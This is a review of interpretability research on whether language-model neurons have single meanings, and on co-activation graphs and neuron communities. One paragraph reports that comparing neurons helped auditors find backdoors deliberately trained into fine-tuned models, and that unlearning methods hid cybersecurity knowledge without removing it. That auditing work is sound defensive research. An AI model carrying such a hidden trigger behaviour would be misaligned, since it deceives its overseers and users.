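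Readable neurons don't make a fact easy to edit, because someone would still have to change dozens of them. "Related" is also a loose standard. Neurons for Europe, cities, rivers and tourism all seem related to Paris, but many of them would seem related to Rome too. Researchers could check this by asking judges whether the neurons for one fact are related to a different fact. If the judges often said yes, the labels would be little help in explaining how the model recalls either fact.

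Another response is to give up on single neurons and look for combinations. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) does this by factorising the activations into two smaller matrices:

A ≈ Z Y

The matrix A has a row for each neuron and a column for each token. Each column of Z is a combination of neurons, and Y contains the strength of each combination on each token. These strengths can't be negative. For instance, if two neurons have activations of 4 and 2 on one token and 2 and 1 on another, the combination (2, 1) accounts for both tokens, with a strength of 2 on the first and 1 on the second.

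On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these combinations of neurons steered the models better than SAE features or difference in means. Related features often reused the same neurons. A neuron with no clear meaning on its own may therefore have a consistent role alongside others.

### The car and the dogs

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found the circuit behind the early case for superposition. In this circuit, a car detector in InceptionV1 connects to dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later layers to recover.

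In a made-up example, the car detector could store a car by adding 0.3 to each of ten dog neurons. The car would then weakly activate all ten, while a picture of one dog breed would strongly activate only one or two. A later neuron that adds up all ten would get 3 from the car, and with suitable negative weights elsewhere it could distinguish the car from a dog. The stored car is useful only if some later neuron responds to the combination.

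Cammarata now reports that none does. He thinks the connections reflect ordinary generalisation, in which the network reuses what it has learned about one thing for another. The circuit was the only example *Zoom In* gave, and he knows of no other with the right shape. His correction removes an important piece of evidence for superposition in real networks, but it doesn't show that superposition never happens in them.

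Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep networks learn. With the same training data and network size, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He attributes the original result to an architecture that overloaded the later layers and to weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were.

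He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large network has a separate neuron for each kind. If networks responded to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated concepts together, the smallest should instead have had the most incoherent neurons.

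These results concern networks that Cammarata built to be better behaved, so we can't infer from them how legible every vision model is. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, a 2012 image network, with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. On two measures of completeness and in a user study, the neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this could be another effect of early architectures, but it means we can't assume neurons are the best units of every network.

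### How a neuron acquires a second meaning

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains related meanings during training, each of which can lead to others. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the neuron after training would think its inputs were unrelated.

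Recursive generalization predicts that each new meaning a neuron takes on should be close to one it already had. Under superposition, almost any rare pair of concepts could share a neuron, because the network combines concepts that don't interfere with each other. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture, which still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret, and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. They had taken on new meanings that he considers reasonable and close to their earlier ones.

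People can easily find connections between the things a neuron responds to after the fact. A cat's eyes and a car's headlights are both pairs of bright, round shapes, so someone could easily claim that a neuron's response to one developed from its response to the other. Watching the neuron during training gives better evidence because it shows the order in which the responses appeared, but someone still has to decide which steps between them count as small.

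### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. He calls a neuron's positive and negative activations its two poles and counts the jobs of each pole separately.

| Jobs of a neuron pole | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

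He reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs could be unrelated.

Cammarata says that the estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on several thresholds. The count depends heavily on how weak an activation raters consider. One neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, but its weaker ones also concern other sea voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A rater could count anywhere from one to three jobs there, depending on how strict they are. Raters also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two.

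The tools can also make a neuron seem to have more jobs than it does. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The neuron was predicting that word, but the tool's assessment of context used only the earlier text. When Cammarata examined strong activations more closely in small samples, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying on any single score, but included one because early readers wanted a rough number. inneratom-ai, who replicated part of Goodfire's work, plan a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

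### Modes

Tigges and colleagues looked for evidence in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and named three results that would have counted against treating single neurons as meaningful units. The first was that single neurons rarely have an identifiable role, and the meaningful units are clusters or directions instead. The second was that neurons take extreme values on inputs too varied for a short description. The third was that the descriptions are too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron activates.

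One definition of a neuron's job is based on circuits. For a given activation, researchers trace which earlier neurons caused it and how later neurons use the output. They then identify what each of these small circuits computes and cluster the circuits into groups called modes. Two texts about different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to list. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

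Weighting modes by their effect makes sense for explaining what a neuron usually does, but the rare mode could be the one that matters if the aim is to catch rare bad behaviour. Someone who labelled the neuron "Colorado" would be right nearly all the time but would not expect it to respond to tornadoes.

### Strong and weak activations

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions predict stronger activations more precisely. This seems to contradict Oikarinen and Weng, who found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that produced weaker activations were often very different from those that produced the strongest, and couldn't be reliably predicted from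 them.

A researcher who reads only the few tokens that activate a neuron most strongly can miss most of what it does, even when reading the top 3% would show most of it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on 0.1% of tokens, 2 on another 5% and 0 on the rest, and its effect is proportional to its activation. The strongest 0.1% of tokens then account for about 9% of its total effect, because the weaker activations are 50 times as common, but the top 3% account for about 62%.

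That is only a possible explanation, and the two studies also differ in their models and methods. Oikarinen and Weng draw a different conclusion about jobs, too. They propose describing each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as

activation ≈ 3 × (dog) + 1 × (fur) + 0.5 × (grass)

In this description, a neuron has a list of weights, and the number of jobs we count depends on where we choose to cut off the list.

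### Descriptions that predict a neuron

AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it. A description can sound convincing and still be wrong, so Tigges and colleagues tested the agents' descriptions in three main ways. They gave each description to a judge model.

In the detection test, the judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy, as it did in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test. An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive when the neuron rarely activates strongly. If it does so in one of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both on those passages and on the rest, the judge will wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it flags correctly.

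The simulation test covered only text where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron the judge's predictions could repair:

score = damage repaired by the simulation / greatest damage that could be repaired

The score was 73%. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010, of which at most 0.008 was repairable, this score would mean that the simulation repaired 0.0058, or 58% of the full increase. This test is more demanding than detection because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use.

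In the third test, input synthesis, a model used the description to write text meant to activate the neuron. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description probably wouldn't produce such text. But a neuron with two jobs can pass the test even if its description covers only one of them, because a single kind of text can produce a record activation.

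All three tests therefore show that the descriptions give some correct information about when neurons are strongly active. To find out whether a description is complete, researchers would have to start from the neuron's activations and count how many it doesn't explain.

### The share of neurons and the number

Tigges and colleagues also argue that neurons are sparse, because ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058, which would typically lower the probability of the right token by about 6%.

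The ablation result is evidence that the model doesn't depend much on large numbers of weak contributions. It is weaker evidence about whether a neuron has one job, because a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could be among the strongest on a token about either, and the ablation would keep it in both cases.

The figure also comes from only one model. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without separate experts), and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share in Gemma 3 falling from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

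| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For a person trying to follow a model's computation, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for one token, however good they are. But these neurons have to preserve the model's entire prediction, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to explain a single choice between two verb forms.

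The share in Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, which always runs, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. When they ranked all the neurons together, so that the shared expert's weak activations could be dropped too, the model needed to keep 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. By this measure the model is still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

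### Sorted tokens and ordinary text

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router decides which experts process each token. This can make a neuron look more selective than it is. If a neuron would activate on dates, prices and chess moves, but its expert receives only dates, all its strongest activations will be on dates.

inneratom-ai found signs of this. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, the researchers replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard algorithm that clusters similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their selectivity came from the sorting.

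Calling the imagined neuron a date detector would still be accurate, because the neuron never receives the other tokens while the model runs. The objection is to using expert neurons as evidence about neurons in general. It may also not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai haven't yet checked that model. Cammarata reports similar results for dense models, which have no router.

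The choice of text can mislead in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap cite research from 2021 in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what texts Goodfire used, because researchers most need interpretability when a model does something new. The blogger suggests testing neurons on:

- patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
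- gibberish and "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The blogger also proposes that, at a minimum, we should learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt. A "Colorado" neuron that activates on the word "Colorado" doesn't meet this standard. The "John" neuron might, because a reader couldn't tell from the prompt that the model uses the same neuron for a hacking tool and an evangelist.

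### Neurons against trained tools

If neurons are good units, they should also be useful, and using them requires no extra training. In Shone and Dunlap's second article, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readouts. Shone and Dunlap then used the neurons to detect harmful text and the neurons' output vectors to steer models.

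The neurons were generally better detectors than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had a similar weakness in *AxBench*, where trained probes were among the best detectors. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors, which is a better result than SAE features got in *AxBench*, though the two studies used different tests.

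Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. Some of the fine-tuned models had hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into them, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours, partly because fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. Researchers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from another set of models. Evidence from the neurons helped show that most of the methods tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

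None of these uses requires a neuron to have only one job. A neuron that responds to both malware and medieval poetry would still be a good malware detector on most websites, because few of them mention medieval poetry. The steering results are more relevant, because a vector that mixed unrelated concepts would probably also change the model's text in unwanted ways.

### Testing the claim

The three studies define "one job" differently, so their percentages don't measure the same thing. Cammarata allows related offshoots and treats each pole separately. Tigges and colleagues count circuits that compute the same thing and give more weight to those with larger effects. Shone and Dunlap ask whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same moment. In all three studies, neurons were more orderly than most researchers had assumed.

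Each definition also relies on someone deciding what is related. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why that is risky. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the many comparisons involved. Interpretability methods have likewise produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Meloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

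One baseline for neurons is a random direction in the same layer's activations. Tigges and colleagues also use this kind of baseline. If random directions had as few modes as neurons and could be described as accurately, the neurons would not be special.

Another possibility is that a neuron's meanings are an arbitrary mixture. To test this, researchers could take pairs of meanings from the same neuron, shuffle them to create false pairs, and ask judges to rate how related each pair is without knowing which are real. If judges called 90% of the real pairs related but also 85% of the false ones, the 90% would mostly reflect their ability to find connections. If they called only 20% of the false pairs related, the meanings would not be arbitrary, whether one counted them as one job or several.

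## What a co-activation graph shows

A co-activation graph links neurons that tend to be active on the same inputs. It gives evidence about which neurons work together, information that even a perfect description of each neuron would leave out. Circuit discovery can also find this information, but only for one chosen behaviour at a time, while a co-activation graph doesn't require choosing a behaviour.

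### Nodes and edges

The nodes can be neurons, SAE features, transcoder features or coordinates of the residual stream. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses SAE features from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 because neurons are often polysemantic. InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars, for example, would have edges to both cat neurons and car neurons, and could merge the two groups. A graph of SAE features can still miss edges. If absorption keeps a "starts with S" feature inactive on "short", that feature may have no edge to the features for that word.

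The weight of an edge is usually a correlation. Pearson's correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the activations, so it is also 1 if they always rise together but not in proportion.

Gated neurons can have large negative activations, so two neurons can be active on exactly the same texts and still have a correlation of 0. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5 on French text and −5 on recipes, neuron B has 5 on both, and both neurons are at 0 on everything else. If French text and recipes are equally common, the correlation between A and B is 0. Taking absolute values first raises it to 1, but the graph then no longer shows whether a neuron is adding a vector or subtracting it.

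### Correcting for how often a neuron is active

Researchers can also count the inputs on which both neurons are active. The raw count is misleading because two neurons that are each active on most inputs will often be active together by chance. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) calls this a confound from neuron popularity.

The usual correction compares the count with what chance would produce. If neuron A is active on a share a of N prompts and neuron B on a share b, then

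expected count = N a b

z = (observed count − expected count) / √[N a b (1 − a)(1 − b)]

The square root is the standard deviation of the count if the neurons are unrelated. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, and one neuron is active on 1,000 of them and the other on 500. By chance, both should be active on 50 prompts. If both are active on 120, the excess is 70, the standard deviation is 6.5 and z is 10.7. The second pair in the table has the same excess, but the evidence that its neurons are related is far weaker.

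| Prompts with A active | Prompts with B active | Expected | Observed | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 120 | 10.7 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,570 | 2.8 |

A relationship with a high z-score is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be weak. Dividing z by √N gives the correlation between the two neurons' on-or-off patterns, which is only 0.107 for the first pair. Even if B were never active without A, the correlation would be 0.69, because A is active on twice as many prompts as B. A strict correlation threshold therefore removes edges between neurons that are often active and neurons that are rarely active, even when the rarely active neuron is active only alongside the other.

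A graph of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, so about 67,000 pairs would have a z-score above 3 even if all the neurons were unrelated.

Some researchers also remove the most common nodes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* sets apart "always on" neurons that are among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, though it links neurons by their influence on the output rather than their activity.

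### Finding communities

Next, researchers divide the graph into communities. The most common measure of a good division is modularity, which compares the edges inside each community with the number expected if edges were placed at random:

modularity = Σ [L/m − γ (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over communities. L is the number of edges inside a community, d is the total number of edge ends attached to its nodes, and m is the number of edges in the whole graph. The resolution parameter γ is normally 1, and raising it tends to produce smaller communities.

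A graph of two triangles joined by a single edge has seven edges, so m is 7. Its modularity is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36, when each triangle is treated as a community, and 0 when all six nodes are put in one community. The division most people would choose therefore has the higher modularity.

The same six nodes could be part of a larger graph, with no edges to the rest of it. Once the whole graph has at least 25 edges, merging the triangles increases modularity, even though the triangles are unchanged. Adding unrelated neurons to a study can therefore change which of the original neurons are grouped together.

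The Constant Potts Model, which *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* uses at several resolutions, avoids this:

score = Σ [L − γ n(n − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of nodes in a community, so γ acts as a minimum density. One of the nine possible edges between the triangles exists, so the triangles merge if γ is below 1/9. They stay separate if γ is between 1/9 and 1, and every node forms its own community if γ is above 1. These thresholds don't depend on the size of the rest of the graph, but the researcher still has to choose γ.

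A large graph has too many possible divisions to try them all, so researchers use search algorithms such as Leiden. Leiden starts with each node in its own community, moves nodes between communities to raise the score, and breaks up badly connected communities. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. The result can depend on the order in which it visits the nodes.

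### From brain scans to image classifiers

The idea of a co-activation graph comes from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the brain as an indirect measure of neural activity. Researchers link brain regions whose signals rise and fall together and call the result a functional network. The links are statistical, so two regions may be linked without a direct nerve connection between them.

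Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, applied this to three image classifiers under the name "co-activation graph". One network classified handwritten digits, one clothes, and one everyday objects and animals. The nodes included neurons, convolutional filters and the output classes. A filter responds at many places in an image, so they averaged its responses to get one number per image. They calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of nodes and, for the digit and clothing networks, kept edges above 0.3. They chose this threshold by trial, aiming to keep clear positive correlations without breaking the graph into pieces.

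Including the output classes makes the graph easier to read, because a community that contains "cat" and "dog" already has a partial label. Horta and colleagues found that most of the classifiers' mistakes were between classes that had many neurons in common. A table of mistakes would also show which classes a network confuses. The graph adds a list of neurons that might be involved, but a neuron can correlate with "cat" without affecting that class's score.

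### Graphs built from weights

Researchers can also build a graph without running the network on any data. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), the nodes are neurons and the edges come from the weights between them. The paper divides each network into 12 groups using spectral clustering, which looks for a division with a low normalised cut. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the definition:

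n-cut = ½ Σ (edge weight leaving the group / total edge weight attached to the group)

For the two triangles, this is ½ × (1/7 + 1/7), or 0.14. A low value means the groups have few connections to one another. To judge whether a trained network's value is unusually low, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* makes 50 comparison networks by shuffling the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the same weights, so a difference in value can't come merely from the trained network having a few very large ones.

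A graph of weights shows which influences between neurons are possible, while a graph of activations shows what happened on a particular dataset, so the two can look completely different. Two neurons in the same layer of a transformer have no weights between them, but their activations may have a correlation of 1. A neuron's output vector can also line up closely with a later neuron's input vector even though the two are never active on the same text.

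### Predicting performance from a graph

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built about 10,000 graphs per model, one for each text. The nodes, which they call neurons, are the coordinates of the residual stream at one layer. Each edge is the Pearson correlation between two coordinates over the text's 256 to 1,024 tokens. They then used a method they call graph probing, which trains a probe to predict from a text's graph how well the model predicted that text.

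The probes predicted perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives the share of the variance in perplexity that each probe explained on new texts.

| Model | Linear probe, activations | Linear probe, graph | Nonlinear probe, activations | Nonlinear probe, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
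| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

With only 1% of the edges, the graphs still explained more than 0.6. Graphs also predicted the year of an artwork or the location of a place better than activations did, though by a smaller margin.

The correlations clearly contain information about perplexity, but this information may not concern how the model works. A graph could reflect how repetitive a text is, for example, and repetitive texts are easy to predict. It could also reflect the text's length, since chance correlations between unrelated coordinates are typically about 0.06 over 256 tokens but 0.03 over 1,024. Models tend to predict better with more context, so length is also related to perplexity. A probe given only the text's length and a measure of repetition would be a useful baseline.

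Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs, the nodes with the strongest overall connections. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the 50 strongest hubs in the average graph were hubs for every text. Zeroing the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 45% to 70% across five models. Zeroing random coordinates reduced it by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active ones reduced it less than zeroing hubs did.

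Large values therefore don't fully explain why the hubs are important. But setting a coordinate to zero removes both the coordinate and its edges, so the experiment doesn't show that the model relies on the correlations.

Building the graph from residual stream coordinates creates another problem, because the stream's axes are largely arbitrary. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates a correlation of 0.8 in absolute value. The graph's edges, hubs and communities would therefore depend on the choice of axes, a problem that a graph of true neurons doesn't have.

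### Functional networks and modules in language models

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues used independent component analysis, another method from fMRI research. It treats the recorded activity as a mixture of a few hidden signals that are as independent of one another as possible. The units that contribute strongly to one signal form a network, and a unit can belong to several networks. The units in this paper are the coordinates of MLP outputs, not neurons in the usual sense.

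The researchers extracted ten template networks from 100 texts of each of four kinds: news, encyclopedia entries, mathematics and code. They then looked for similar networks in other individual texts. Two networks matched if they shared more than 20% of the distinct units found across both. Two networks of 30 units each would match if they shared 11, so nearly two-thirds of the units in each could differ.

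Across all templates and kinds of text, there were 2,716 matches for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 for ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues think that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks from one short text are too few to find the templates again. They may be right, but these results don't yet show that the larger models have stable networks. Masking the networks did far more damage than masking a larger random set of units. This shows that the networks contain important units, but not that each network is a functional group.

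Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used the activations of neurons throughout three Qwen2.5 models. They divided the neurons and the input texts into K modules at the same time, so that each group of neurons would be especially active on its own group of texts. Their algorithm maximises

score = average activation within modules × balance

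where balance is the harmonic mean, over modules, of the number of neurons times the number of texts. Two modules with 50 neurons and 50 texts each have a balance of 2,500. If one module instead has 90 of each and the other 10, it falls to about 198. Without this factor, the algorithm could get a high average by creating several tiny modules.

In Qwen2.5-7B with ten modules, the algorithm scored 25.2, in the paper's units, against 16.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. A gap is unsurprising, since the other methods weren't designed to maximise this score. The advantage was much smaller in a more independent test, where a linear classifier predicted a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, using only the average activation of each module. The classifier was right 75.4% of the time with the algorithm's modules and 73.4% with the best alternative.

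When Yu and colleagues divided the neurons into ten modules, one seemed to handle algorithmic programming. With 20, there were separate modules for analysing code and for software and systems. They see this as evidence of a hierarchy of functions. But the method always produces the chosen number of modules and puts every neuron in exactly one, so modules will tend to look more specialised as their number increases, whether or not the model has a hierarchy. They assigned each neuron to a single module as a simplification, to capture its main function.

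In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used larger parts as nodes, namely blocks of weights in Llama 2 and two related models. They had ChatGPT list the skills needed to answer questions from 174 datasets, and pruned the models separately for each dataset to see which blocks kept the most weights. Two blocks have a strong edge if they matter for the same skills.

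The communities of blocks differed significantly in their mix of skills, but the communities of skills did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the blocks in the community associated with a set of skills, and this gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of random blocks. Fine-tuning all the blocks worked best. Skills therefore seem only partly localised, at least at this scale. The edges are also not corrected for how often each block survives pruning, so a block that survives on every dataset will have strong links to almost everything.

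### A connectome for Gemma 3

Neuroscientists call a map of a brain's connections a connectome. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin use the term for co-activation graphs of Gemma 3's transcoder features. They used a million tokens of educational web text to build one graph of 16,384 features for each MLP layer of the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

Both models showed four properties known from the cerebral cortex, with similar values:

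- small-world topology, in which neighbours of a node tend to be neighbours of each other and any two nodes are only a few steps apart
- modular communities
- hubs with very many connections
- a difference between the structural and the functional network

Deng and Jin suggest that learning to predict text pushes models towards an organisation like the cortex's. However, several of these properties are also common in social networks and other systems that are not much like a brain.

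Some of this structure also follows from how correlations work. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. A graph that connects every pair with a correlation above 0.3 will therefore connect all three in a triangle. As a result, a correlation graph will contain many more triangles than a graph with the same number of randomly placed edges, even if nothing in the model is organised into groups. A better comparison would be the same analysis of a transformer with random weights, especially since Heap and colleagues found that SAE features from such networks can look interpretable.

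### Active together or working together

In many studies, researchers see that neurons are active together and conclude that they work together. Three small examples show how this conclusion can be wrong. Each example has 10,000 prompts and two neurons, A and B, which are either on or off for each prompt.

| What A and B do | Correlation | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect plural nouns, but no later layer reads B's output | 1 | None |
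| Both promote "are", A on 1,000 English prompts and B on 1,000 other prompts | −0.11 | The model loses "are" on B's prompts |
| Each is on for a random half of prompts, and the output requires both | 0 | The output disappears |

In the first case, the strongest possible edge connects a neuron that matters to one that doesn't. Collecting more data won't remove this edge, because the correlation is real.

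In the second case, A and B write the same vector and could replace each other, but there is no positive edge between them. The graph might still group them through a later neuron C, which is active whenever either of them is and has a correlation of 0.67 with each. Whether A and B end up in the same community depends on C's other edges and on the resolution. In the third case, the two neurons work together as closely as possible, but their correlation does not show this.

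Lange (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how often such differences arise in small trained networks. He grouped the hidden units in each layer using "upstream" measures, which compare how units respond to inputs, and "downstream" measures, which compare how changes to the units affect the output. Measures of the same kind usually gave similar groups, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups. Lange's networks were simple and fully connected, so the gap may be different in a transformer, but his result shows that co-active units don't necessarily have similar effects.

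Another reason for caution is that a transformer's residual stream carries information forward, so SAEs in successive layers can find features for the same information even if no layer in between uses it. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) links features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their correlation over the tokens of a single short prompt is above 0.9. Two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1, however strongly each is active. The resulting chain shows that information about China is present in many layers, but it doesn't show that each feature causes the next.

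Deng and colleagues ablated each group of linked features. Typically only two or three groups had a much larger effect on the output than the others, so strong co-activation alone was a poor predictor of a group's effect.

Combining activity with weights is a possible improvement. *Hedonic Neurons* tries a score that multiplies the correlation of two neurons by how different their output vectors are:

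score = (1 − |cosine similarity of output vectors|) × correlation

If the correlation is 0.8, the score is 0.08 for neurons with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and 0.72 for neurons with a similarity of 0.1. The score therefore favours neurons that respond to the same things but contribute something different. It doesn't solve the first case in the table, because the pair gets a perfect score of 1 if B's unread output is perpendicular to A's. The paper's second score measures the interaction between neurons directly, by removing them together.

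### Thresholds, datasets and null models

Every choice in building the graph can change its communities. Horta and colleagues kept correlations above 0.3, while Deng and colleagues required 0.9. A low threshold tends to join most nodes into one large group, and a high one leaves many isolated. Filtering out common nodes can also change the communities. Deng and colleagues dropped features active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus, which would exclude a French feature if 2% of the corpus were French. A community that appears at only one setting is weak evidence about the model.

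The dataset can have an even larger effect. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are in French, 1,000 are recipes, and 900 of the recipes are in French. A neuron for French and a neuron for recipes will both be active on 900 prompts, compared with 100 expected by chance. The correction for popularity doesn't remove this edge, because it accounts for how often each neuron is active but not for which topics occur together in the data.

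A shared topic can create edges even in a balanced dataset. Suppose half of the 10,000 prompts are code. Two neurons are never active on prose, and each is active on a random 20% of the code prompts, independently of the other. Each is therefore active on 1,000 prompts, so the expected number of co-activations is 100. The actual number is about 200, which gives a z-score of 11.1. This is higher than in the earlier example, although the neurons have nothing in common except that both respond to code.

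Researchers guard against such errors with a null model, an artificial version of the data that keeps its known properties and lacks the relationship they are looking for. If the null model produces equally strong communities, the communities are no evidence of that relationship. Several are possible:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each neuron's activations across all prompts | How often each neuron is active | All links, including shared topics |
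| Shuffle only among prompts on the same topic | Activity on each topic | Links within a topic |
| Shift each neuron's activations along the text by a random distance | How long its activity tends to last | Coincidence on particular tokens |
| Rewire the graph at random | The number of edges at each node | All other structure, including triangles that correlations create |

The second would show that the two code neurons have no association beyond both firing on code, because their overlap among code prompts is exactly what chance predicts. The third matters for studies like graph probing, which treat successive tokens as a series. If two neurons each stay active for whole paragraphs, a single coincidence may make them overlap on hundreds of tokens.

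A null model can also keep too much of the data's structure. If each topic is so narrow that it contains only one prompt, shuffling within topics changes nothing, and every real relationship seems to be explained by topic. Researchers therefore have to choose a null model based on what they want to find out. The first is enough to test whether a model has separate neurons for code, but finding groups of neurons that carry out different steps in processing code requires at least the second.

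## Neuron groups tested by intervention

A co-activation graph can link a neuron that affects the model's output with one whose output no later layer uses. To guard against this, researchers can link neurons by their influence on the model's output instead of their activity, or ablate a group after finding it and see whether the output changes. Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire did both in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*.

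### Linking neurons by influence

Shilov and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. They added about half a million prompts of particular kinds, such as code and quiz questions. For each prompt, they estimated each neuron's influence on the model's most likely next token by multiplying the neuron's activation at the last position by the gradient of the token's log-probability. They ignored the sign, so a neuron that makes the token less likely can also score highly.

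They then kept the five highest-scoring of the 14,336 neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They left out the last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons.

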